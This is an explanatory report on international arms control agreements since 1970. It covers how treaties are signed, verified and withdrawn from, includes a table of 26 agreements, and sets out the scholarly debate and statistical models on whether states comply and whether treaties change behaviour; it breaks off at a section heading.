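# International agreements on military technologies since 1970 and why they hold or fail

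## Which agreements have been made since 1970, and what do they control?

In arms control, states agree to limit their own weapons, usually in return for the same limits on others. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the best-known description of it in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They wrote that potential enemies have "strong elements of mutual interest in the avoidance of a war", in holding down the cost of competing in arms, and in limiting the damage if war comes (quoted by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank). An arms control agreement is any agreed limit, legally binding or not, on making, holding, testing, placing, transferring or using a military technology, or on the risks of operating it. Disarmament, the complete elimination of a type of weapon, is one form of arms control. A restraint that a state adopts alone, such as the American halt to nuclear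 testing since 1992, falls outside the definition because it is not an agreement with another state.

*Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, sets out both sides of the debate over whether such agreements are worth having. Supporters argue that agreements make an opponent's forces easier to see, which gives early warning of cheating and makes military planning cheaper. Critics answer that the United States gives up real forces in exchange for a promise, and that without strong enforcement it may be the only party that complies. The catalogue also notes that the Cold War agreements rarely forced Washington or Moscow to change their planned nuclear forces significantly.

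Agreements are also uncommon. States usually compete in military technology with no limits at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a historical survey that Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

### How a treaty begins and ends

A government's representative signs a treaty to endorse its text and signal that the state intends to join. Signing obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose, but does not yet bind it to the treaty's terms. The state formally consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48.

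A treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Each treaty sets its own condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications. The test ban's condition is unusually hard to meet because 44 named states must all ratify, and any one of them can keep the treaty out of force for everyone. By the Congressional Research Service's count, 35 have ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023.

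The main weapons treaties of the period have nearly identical withdrawal clauses, which are summarised in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Seabed Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Because the departing state makes that decision itself, the clause does more to delay withdrawal and require an explanation than to prevent it.

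New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was signed in April 2010 and entered into force in February 2011. It was extended in February 2021 for five years, the only extension it permitted. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and its term ended on 5 February 2026. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) gives these dates. A state that suspends a treaty stops performing its duties but remains a party. The US State Department called Russia's suspension "legally invalid" because the treaty contained no provision for one.

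When an agreement lapses, states can still observe its limits, but they are no longer obliged to. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends with the expiration* (2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not commit to doing so. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that twelve days after the treaty expired, an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no informal understanding to observe its limits.

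### How states check on one another

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. The least intrusive kind relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, used without the other side's help. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place that the inspected state controls. Data exchanges and advance notices of tests or movements fall between the two. They reveal fewer secrets than a visit but depend on the other side telling the truth.

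New START used all of these, and the parties lost them in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that after the 2023 suspension, Russia also stopped exchanging data, sending notifications and sharing telemetry (the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight), and the United States followed. That left each side relying mostly on its own satellites and intelligence. Both governments said they would still announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles, because a separate 1988 agreement requires it.

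International bodies check compliance with some agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants under the NPT, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the chemical weapons ban. The test ban treaty is not in force, but its preparatory commission already runs about 90 percent of a planned 337 stations and laboratories that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. The commission cannot send inspectors until the treaty takes effect.

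### Twenty-six agreements

Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage at which it limits a weapon: access to the technology, development and production, the quantity held in peacetime, or use in war. This section adds three categories to cover agreements since 1970 that restrict where a state may put a weapon, restrict testing, or try only to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. Many agreements fit several categories. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans use as well as production, and the INF Treaty banned the production and flight-testing of the missiles it eliminated. Each agreement appears once below, under its main limit.

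"NTM" stands for national technical means and "WMD" for weapons of mass destruction, meaning nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations in 1991. Most party totals are rounded because states join and leave. Sources also count differently. SIPRI lists 192 parties to the NPT and the Congressional Research Service lists 191, because SIPRI includes Taiwan.

| Stage | Agreement | Signed (in force) | Parties | What it controls | Verification | Status, late 2026 |
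|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 (1975) | Over 185 | Making and holding germ and toxin weapons | No inspectors; complaints to the UN Security Council | In force |
| Production | Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 (1997) | About 190 | Making, holding and using chemical weapons | Declarations and OPCW inspections | In force |
| Production | Mine Ban Convention | 1997 (1999) | About 160 | Making, holding, transferring and using anti-personnel mines | Yearly national reports | In force; five European states left in 2025–26 |
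| Production | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 (2010) | About 110 | Making, holding, transferring and using cluster munitions | Yearly national reports | In force; Lithuania left in 2025 |
| Production | Nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) | 2017 (2021) | Over 70 | Making, holding and using nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards | In force; no nuclear-armed members |
| Numbers | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 (1972) | US, USSR | Sites for missile defence | NTM | Ended: US withdrew in 2002 |
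| Numbers | SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 (1972) | US, USSR | Launchers for long-range missiles | NTM | Ended: lapsed in 1977 |
| Numbers | SALT II | 1979 (never) | US, USSR | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | NTM | Never in force |
| Numbers | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 (1988) | US, USSR | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km, cut to zero | On-site inspection, NTM | Ended: US withdrew in 2019 |
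| Numbers | Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1990 (1992) | 30 at its fullest | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | On-site inspection, data exchange | Dormant: Russia withdrew in 2023, US and NATO allies suspended |
| Numbers | START I | 1991 (1994) | US, USSR and its nuclear successor states | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | On-site inspection, NTM | Ended: lapsed in 2009 |
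| Numbers | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 2002 (2003) | US, Russia | Deployed long-range warheads | None of its own | Ended: New START replaced it in 2011 |
| Numbers | New START | 2010 (2011) | US, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | On-site inspection until 2020, NTM | Ended: lapsed in February 2026 |
| Place | Seabed Treaty | 1971 (1972) | About 95 | WMD on the ocean floor beyond 12 nautical miles | Observation by other parties | In force |
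| Place | Moon Agreement | 1979 (1984) | Fewer than 20 | WMD and military bases on the Moon | Right to visit facilities | In force |
| Testing | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 (1990) | US, USSR | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | NTM, on-site measurement | In force |
| Testing | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 (never) | 187 signed, 178 ratified (May 2025) | All nuclear explosions | Worldwide sensor network | Never in force |
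| Transfer | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 (1970) | 191 | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | IAEA safeguards and inspections | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Transfer | Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Exports of missiles, drones and their parts | None | Operating; not legally binding |
| Transfer | Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | About 40 | Exports of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses | Exchange of information | Operating; not legally binding |
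| Transfer | Arms Trade Treaty | 2013 (2014) | About 115 | International sales of conventional arms | Yearly national reports | In force |
| Use | Environmental Modification (ENMOD) Convention | 1977 (1978) | About 80 | Altering the environment as a weapon | Complaints to the UN Security Council | In force |
| Use | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1980 (1983) | Over 120 | Use of mines, incendiaries, blinding lasers and others | No inspectors | In force |
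| Accident | Accidents Measures Agreement | 1971 (1971) | US, USSR | Duty to warn of accidental or unexplained nuclear detonations | None | In force |
| Accident | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1972 (1972) | US, USSR | Conduct of warships and aircraft near each other | None; regular meetings of the two navies | In force |
| Accident | Open Skies Treaty | 1992 (2002) | About 30 | Unarmed observation flights over one another's territory | The flights themselves | In force without the US (left 2020) and Russia (left 2021) |

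Seventeen of the 26 are in force or, in the case of the two voluntary export arrangements, still operating. Six have ended, and two never entered into force. Nobody has formally ended the remaining one, the CFE Treaty, but the states whose armies it was meant to limit no longer apply it, so a stricter count would have seven ended agreements. Counting Open Skies as in force is also a judgement call, since the United States and Russia, the two countries with the most to observe, have both withdrawn.

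All eight agreements that capped numbers have ended, gone dormant or never taken effect. Outside that category, only the comprehensive test ban is not in force. Most of the losses were also agreements between Washington and Moscow. The two made ten of the 26 as a pair, or in the case of START I with the other Soviet successor states, and only the limit on large tests and the two agreements about accidents survive. Of the 16 with wider membership, 14 are in force or operating. Because most of the numerical limits were between these two countries, the table alone is not enough to tell whether such limits are fragile in themselves or whether the relationship between the two countries is. "In force" describes an agreement's legal status, not compliance, and a state can break a treaty for years without leaving it.

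SALT I lapsed in 1977, SALT II never took effect, and START I entered into force only in 1994. Between 1977 and 1994, any restraint on American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range missiles rested on political promises. This gap qualifies a common description of New START's end, reported in the Los Angeles Times, as the first time in more than half a century that the two largest arsenals had no binding caps.

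### Why the stage matters

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of gas and bacteria in war, and as SIPRI notes, several states reserved the right to use such weapons against countries outside the protocol or in answer to an attack. A government could therefore legally build a stockpile and call it a deterrent. The convention closed that gap and gave each party nine months to destroy what it had or turn it to peaceful purposes. Violations of a ban on production are harder to detect than violations of a ban on use, because germ warfare may leave victims, while a laboratory that makes germs looks much like one that makes vaccines.

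A cap on numbers lets both sides keep the weapon, so much depends on what the negotiators decide to count. Both parties could meet New START's limits and still disagree about whether those limits were fair, because the treaty counted deployed long-range warheads but not the shorter-range "tactical" ones, of which Russia has many more than the United States. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, called that imbalance an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

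Limits on where states may put weapons can be easy to accept because they need not require states to give any up. The Seabed Treaty bans fixing nuclear weapons, or launchers and storage sites for them, to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, but it allows submarines carrying nuclear missiles to pass through the same waters.

Limits on testing apply at an earlier stage, while a weapon is still being developed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty bars the United States and Russia from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but does not limit the size of the bombs they can own. Engineers who cannot test a new high-yield design at full strength have less reason to trust it. A large underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that set it off, which makes testing easier to monitor from outside than most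 other stages.

Transfer rules separate the states that already have a technology from those that do not. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while every other party gives up the right to acquire any. Such rules can slow the spread of a weapon without requiring its owners to give it up first. The unequal terms also create a grievance, and the Congressional Research Service reports that many non-nuclear members are dissatisfied with the lack of progress towards disarmament. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and India, Israel and Pakistan never signed.

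When an agreement restricts only the use of a technology, there may be no violation to detect until a war begins. ENMOD prohibits hostile manipulation of the environment if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It still allows research on changing the weather and doing so for peaceful purposes. The negotiators agreed on definitions of "widespread", "long-lasting" and "severe" but left them out of the treaty's text.

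The accident agreements do not limit either side's weapons. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, both navies keep all their ships, but their captains follow common rules when they meet, so a risky manoeuvre or mock attack is less likely to start a fight. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, places this agreement and the Accidents Measures Agreement among those meant to reduce the chance of nuclear war by improving communication and making intentions clearer. These agreements have little effect on either side's military strength, so they do nothing to slow an arms race.

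### A different list, a different count?

Which agreements to list is a matter of judgment, and Scharre and Lamberth's catalogue differs from the table. It has 35 entries, from a 1675 agreement signed in Strasbourg to New START. Twenty-three date from 1970 or later, counting the two SALT agreements as one. The catalogue omits seven agreements that are in the table: Accidents Measures, Incidents at Sea, the Threshold Test Ban, the Moon Agreement, Open Skies, the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban treaty. It includes some that the table does not: three regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Africa, a group that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials, and a code of conduct on ballistic missiles.

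The Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that campaigns for such agreements, lists 28 in its *Treaties & Agreements*, three of them from before 1970. The list leaves out both accident agreements, ENMOD, the Moon Agreement, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the CFE Treaty and Wassenaar. It includes several that the table does not, such as START II, which never took effect, and the 1994 framework under which North Korea was to replace its reactors.

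Despite these differences, the share of agreements that survive is similar across the lists. By the same test, 15 of Scharre and Lamberth's 23 entries since 1970 are still in force or operating, which is 65 percent, the same share as in the table. On the Arms Control Association's list the figure is 15 of 25, or 60 percent. The lists differ more from the table in the kinds of agreement they include. Both omit Accidents Measures and Incidents at Sea, the two oldest agreements between Washington and Moscow that remain in force.

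## How can we tell whether an agreement changed anything?

Seventeen of the 26 agreements listed above are still in force or operating, but we can't tell from this count whether the parties obey them or whether obeying them makes any difference. Compliance means doing what an agreement requires, for whatever reason. Effect is the difference between what states did and what they would have done without the agreement. A landlocked country with no nuclear weapons complies with the Seabed Treaty, but the treaty has no effect on what it does.

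An agreement can also have an effect without full compliance. A state that exceeds a limit by a fifth has broken its promise, but it may still hold fewer weapons than it would have without the limit. And full compliance may not solve the problem that led states to negotiate. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose parties kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

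Inspectors and satellites can often observe whether states comply with an agreement, but whether it changed their behavior can't be observed directly. That depends on what the states would have done without the agreement, which researchers have to estimate. Researchers disagree about how to do this.

### Why states might usually comply

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, argued that states tend to keep their agreements and that many breaches are not deliberate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, called this the "managerial" view and summarised its explanations for breaches: the treaty's text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions may have changed in ways it cannot control. On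 this view, punishment is usually the wrong response, and better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency should do more good.

SALT I, the 1972 agreement on long-range missile launchers, prohibited deliberate concealment that interfered with national technical means of verification, and the parties argued over shelters that covered missile silos. Chayes and Chayes note that the SALT II negotiators settled the matter with a specific ban on shelters that impeded verification.

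Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect compliance. Governments have limited time for analysis, so once they adopt a rule they tend to follow it rather than keep reassessing its advantages and drawbacks. An official who proposes an open violation has to work hard to persuade others. States also choose which treaties to sign, usually after long bargaining among their own agencies. In the United States, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA help set the country's position in arms control talks, so the final text is likely to reflect their interests.

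The last reason Chayes and Chayes give is that states feel some obligation to keep their promises and react strongly when others do not. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no ABM Treaty in place, the United States would have responded militarily or politically, but that building it in violation of the treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction across the whole relationship.

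In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assume that most states comply with treaties most of the time, and they think nobody could verify this. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against those it violated. Chayes and Chayes consider the opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, equally untestable.

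They also think a treaty needs only a level of compliance that the parties find acceptable given what they wanted from it, rather than perfect compliance. American policy on verification used a similar standard. In 1977 Congress required "adequate verification" of arms control agreements, which officials in the Carter administration took to mean that the United States should be able to spot significant evasion in time to respond.

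### When compliance is easy

If states sign only what suits them, they will mostly comply, but we may learn little about the treaty's effect from their compliance. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom based their reply on this point. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. She finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But she did not record how difficult the pieces were, and her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

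Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Depth is therefore the effect a treaty would have if every state complied with it.

They use a simple model of tariffs to show why deep agreements need more enforcement. Two states each charge a 100 percent tariff, and a treaty would cut both tariffs by the same amount. Each state gains from the treaty, but in any one period it would gain more by cheating while the other complies. The other state can respond by suspending the treaty for *n* periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

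*G* ≤ *B* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ)

where *G* is the extra gain from cheating for one period, *B* is what each state gains per period from the treaty, and *δ* is the value today of a benefit that arrives one period later. Downs and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then cost the cheater about 1.85 times *B*, and even a permanent end to the treaty costs only 19 times *B*.

In one model of a tariff treaty, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the tariff cut gets larger. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but no punishment, however long, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements require stronger punishment whenever each side would prefer to cheat while the other complies.

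Arms agreements can be harder to enforce than in the model. A "period" of cheating lasts until the other side notices, so poor verification raises the gain from cheating. If the cheater can win a decisive military advantage in that time, suspending the treaty may come too late.

Downs and colleagues then looked at the agreements the United States had made since 1945 and judged the SALT agreements to be shallow. SALT I froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at existing levels, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II would have cut launchers and bombers, but it allowed a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles carrying several warheads. The total number of weapons, including cruise missiles on bombers, could have risen by 50 to 70 percent. The Congressional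 Research Service judged the Cold War agreements similarly.

The INF, CFE and START I treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. INF eliminated a whole class of missiles, CFE led to large cuts in conventional forces, and START I reduced the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. None relied on formal penalties. They accept that these agreements went deeper, but question how much deeper, because the baseline is the earlier plans of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

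The objection that the parties had come to want the treaty anyway is fair for START I, which took effect after the Soviet collapse, but weaker for INF, which the two governments signed in 1987. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because observers could explain away every deep treaty kept without enforcement in the same way.

More recent work on conventional weapons partly supports the claim that most agreements are shallow. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) found that agreements between rivals from the end of the First World War onwards preserved the existing military balance in 22 of 29 cases. But rivals can preserve a balance by making equal cuts, so such an agreement may still remove many weapons.

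A shallow agreement may also be worth having. Chayes and Chayes point out that Pentagon officials repeatedly testified during the Cold War that treaties with Moscow made Soviet forces more predictable, which made American planning easier. A cap set at the level both sides already planned might not directly change their weapons, but it could still keep each side from building more out of fear that the other would.

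### Deliberate cheating

The two schools also disagree about why states break agreements. Downs and colleagues use the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the warships of the main naval powers. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so ambiguity can explain part of the dispute over Japanese building on Pacific islands. But it cannot explain why Japan's *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Neither government lacked the capacity to comply, since complying would have meant building less.

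The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. More transparency, the managerial remedy, would have addressed the first problem. Downs and colleagues argue that this would not have been enough, because detection deters violations only if someone responds to them.

These violations show that compliance was poor, but not that the treaty had no effect. Without it, the navies might have built even larger cruisers, or more of them. To find out, we would need to estimate what they would have built if there had been no treaty.

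### Who signs in the first place

Estimating a treaty's effect by comparing the states that signed it with those that did not can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 states can join a treaty that bans a certain weapon. Seventy of them never wanted the weapon, and all seventy sign. The other thirty are tempted to build it. Twenty of these sign, but five of the twenty build it anyway. The remaining ten do not sign, and five of them build it.

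| | Signed | Signers that built | Stayed out | Outsiders that built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wanted the weapon | 70 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tempted | 20 | 5 (25%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| All states | 90 | 5 (5.6%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |

Among all states, 5.6 percent of signers build the weapon, compared with 50 percent of non-signers, a gap of about 44 percentage points. If the treaty had caused that whole gap, it would have stopped 40 states from building the weapon, but only 30 states ever wanted it. The gap greatly overstates the treaty's effect because the 70 uninterested states sign but would never have built the weapon anyway. Researchers call this problem selection, meaning that the states that join differ from the others before the treaty can affect them.

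Comparing only the states tempted to build the weapon shrinks the gap to 25 percentage points. If half of the twenty tempted signers would have built it without the treaty, the treaty stopped five of them.

The treaty may not have caused even the smaller gap. Suppose ten of the tempted signers were only mildly tempted and would never have built the weapon, while the other ten were as determined as the ten outsiders. If five of those determined signers and five of the outsiders built it, the treaty had no effect, but the numbers in the table would be the same. The comparison can also understate the treaty's effect. Suppose allies had pressed the most determined states into signing, so that 16 of the 20 tempted signers would have built the weapon without the treaty. The treaty would then have stopped 11 of them, more than twice as many as the comparison suggests.

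von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found strong signs of selection in real data on an economic treaty. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and similar transactions. Her data covered up to 133 member states from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per state per year. Signatories had restrictions in about 26 percent of these observations and non-signatories in about 76 percent. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, had earlier controlled for measurable differences between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27 percent less likely to impose restrictions.

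Von Stein found that the share of states with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. States about to sign already behaved much like states that had signed, partly because the IMF generally encouraged members to accept the obligation only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

States might instead have changed early to build a reputation that the treaty would then protect, in which case the treaty deserves some of the credit. Von Stein thought this unlikely. Restrictions became somewhat more common again a couple of years after signature, which would be odd for a government guarding its reputation. And long before signature, the states that eventually signed already differed from those that never did.

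She then built a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and separately estimated what led states to sign, what led signatories to restrict payments and what led non-signatories to restrict them. Unmeasured factors that made states more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments, with a correlation of about −0.53. After she accounted for this, the legal commitment itself seemed to do little to constrain states.

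Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusion. They argued that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still hold them to their promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient. They also objected that her model relied on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes were distributed. When they instead compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar measured characteristics, they again found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate. The two studies of the same treaty reached nearly opposite answers mainly because they handled selection differently.

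### Does joining the NPT make a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons?

The same difficulty affects research on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviews 13 earlier statistical studies. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

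Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on these studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate case, estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT given its circumstances, and then paired cases inside the treaty with very similar cases outside it. In the invented example, they aimed to compare only the tempted states. In the matched sample, they estimated that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14 percent chance for a member.

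CSIS calls this the most credible statistical estimate of the treaty's effect so far, but the method can match states only on what researchers can measure. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it, so a determined state and a mildly curious one may look identical in the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this problem and found that only quite large hidden differences would reverse the direction of their result. That gives some reassurance, but smaller differences could still mean the true effect is much weaker than estimated.

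The data have weaknesses that matching cannot fix. Few states have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change a study's findings. The comparison group also comes mostly from the past. Around 1990, Argentina, Brazil, China and France were still outside the treaty, but all four have since joined, as has almost every other state. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what joining did in past decades than of what would happen if a current member left.

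Comparing members with outsiders could also understate the NPT's effect. The treaty may have made nuclear weapons less respectable everywhere, or reassured an outsider that its neighbours would not build them. Either would have made outsiders less likely to seek the weapons too, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

### A review of treaties in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) brings together statistical research on treaties of all kinds. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better-designed studies.

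Researchers found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the only consistent exception. Enforcement provisions were the only treaty design choice that showed potential to make agreements in other fields more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a briefing for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, draws the same lesson.

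This supports Downs and colleagues, who had cited trade as a case where enforcement grew stronger as agreements became deeper. Under the old world trade rules, member states had formally authorised retaliation only once. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made authorisation close to automatic. But trade treaties differ from other treaties in more than their penalties. Exporters gain directly from them and lobby to keep them, and researchers can measure trade flows far more easily than torture or secret weapons programmes. The review also gives some support to Chayes and Chayes, because Hoffman and colleagues concluded that successful treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than slower legal processes.

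The review is a weak guide to arms control because little of the research it could draw on concerned weapons. Even if it had included all 13 earlier studies of the NPT, they would have made up less than 6 percent of its 224 evaluations. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a similar review, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the policy areas to compare, and does not mention arms. An average across such different subjects could hide an arms treaty that worked well or one that did nothing.

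### Evidence from single agreements

Most agreements on weapons have too few parties for statistical analysis; New START, for example, had two. Researchers can instead reconstruct what each government wanted and planned, and CSIS recommends detailed historical studies of this kind for the NPT as well. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines: the forces a state had when it signed, and the rate at which those forces had been growing. A cap well below both probably required a real change. SALT I's freeze on land-based missile launchers fails this test for the United States, which was not building any.

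If a state gave up a weapon years before it signed a treaty, the treaty is less likely to have caused the decision, although the state may have been preparing to join. What states do after an agreement ends is also evidence. If the United States and Russia add warheads soon after New START's expiry, that suggests the treaty was holding them back, unless a new threat explains the increase. If neither does, the limits may have mattered little, or the two governments may need more time to build.

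## Why do rivals limit some weapons and not others?

Rivals usually arm without agreeing to limits, so for most weapons there is no agreement whose effect could be estimated. When rivals do accept limits, they leave out some weapons that worry them just as much as the ones they cover. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their launchers for long-range missiles, but their three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 all failed.

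*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arming is puzzling for the same reason as war. War is destructive, so two governments would both do better to agree on its likely outcome without fighting. Arms races are wasteful in the same way. If both sides build a hundred missiles and neither gains on the other, they could have built none and kept the money. If the race would leave one side stronger, the weaker side could concede in advance what the stronger one would later be able to demand, and both would save the cost of the weapons. Yet war is rare, while nearly every state arms all the time. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output.

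Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for why rivals leave some weapons unlimited, because states can choose how much to hide. Although a government cannot easily prove how hard it would fight, it can prove that it is not building missiles by letting the other side look. Enough inspectors in enough places would quickly expose any cheating, so neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation must therefore show why states so often refuse to let inspectors in.

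One explanation is the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose militarily useful secrets. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns the base's layout and the condition of its other weapons, which would help an attacker.

### Deals without inspectors

In a closed deal, each side monitors the other only by its own means, such as satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman model this as two states bargaining in each period over how to divide disputed goods. The arming state can secretly invest in a new weapon, and the monitor can respond by attacking or by arming as well. The model treats these responses alike because both protect the monitor's position at some loss to itself. Under a deal, the monitor offers better terms in the dispute as long as it sees no sign of arming. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend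 the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

A closed deal is possible if, and only if,

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*)

where:

- *δ* discounts future benefits, as in the tariff model above.
- *λ* is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapon.
- *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet produced the weapon. Once the weapon exists, everyone knows about it.
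- *k* is the cost of one period of investment.
- *W* is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it has the weapon.
- *V* is what the arming state gets if the deal collapses.
- *S* is the surplus, meaning what the two states have to share under the deal minus what they would get between them if it collapsed.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from getting the weapon minus the cost of investing in it. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. *S* is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for not arming, because it would do better without the deal if it offered more. The arming state loses that reward if its investment succeeds or if the monitor catches it trying.

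The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the disputed goods are worth 1 in each period and *δ* is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the deal collapses, the arming state gets 5.5 and the monitor gets 4, which makes *S* 0.5. One period of investment costs 0.1 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing the weapon, which would raise the arming state's value from conflict to 9.

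The temptation to cheat is then −0.1 + 0.09 × 3.5 = 0.215, and the expected punishment is 0.045 + 0.405*τ*. The deal holds only if *τ* is at least about 0.42, so it would hold if satellites caught cheating five times in ten but not if they caught it only three times in ten.

If the weapon is less powerful and *W* is 8 instead of 9, the temptation falls to 0.125 and a detection rate of about 0.20 is enough. Rivals can therefore rely on much poorer intelligence when they limit a weapon that would change the balance of power less. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a technically skilled state that agrees to hold no more than a hundred nuclear weapons. Other states do not need to watch it as closely as they would if it had agreed to hold none, because a few secret bombs matter more when the limit is zero.

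### What inspectors see

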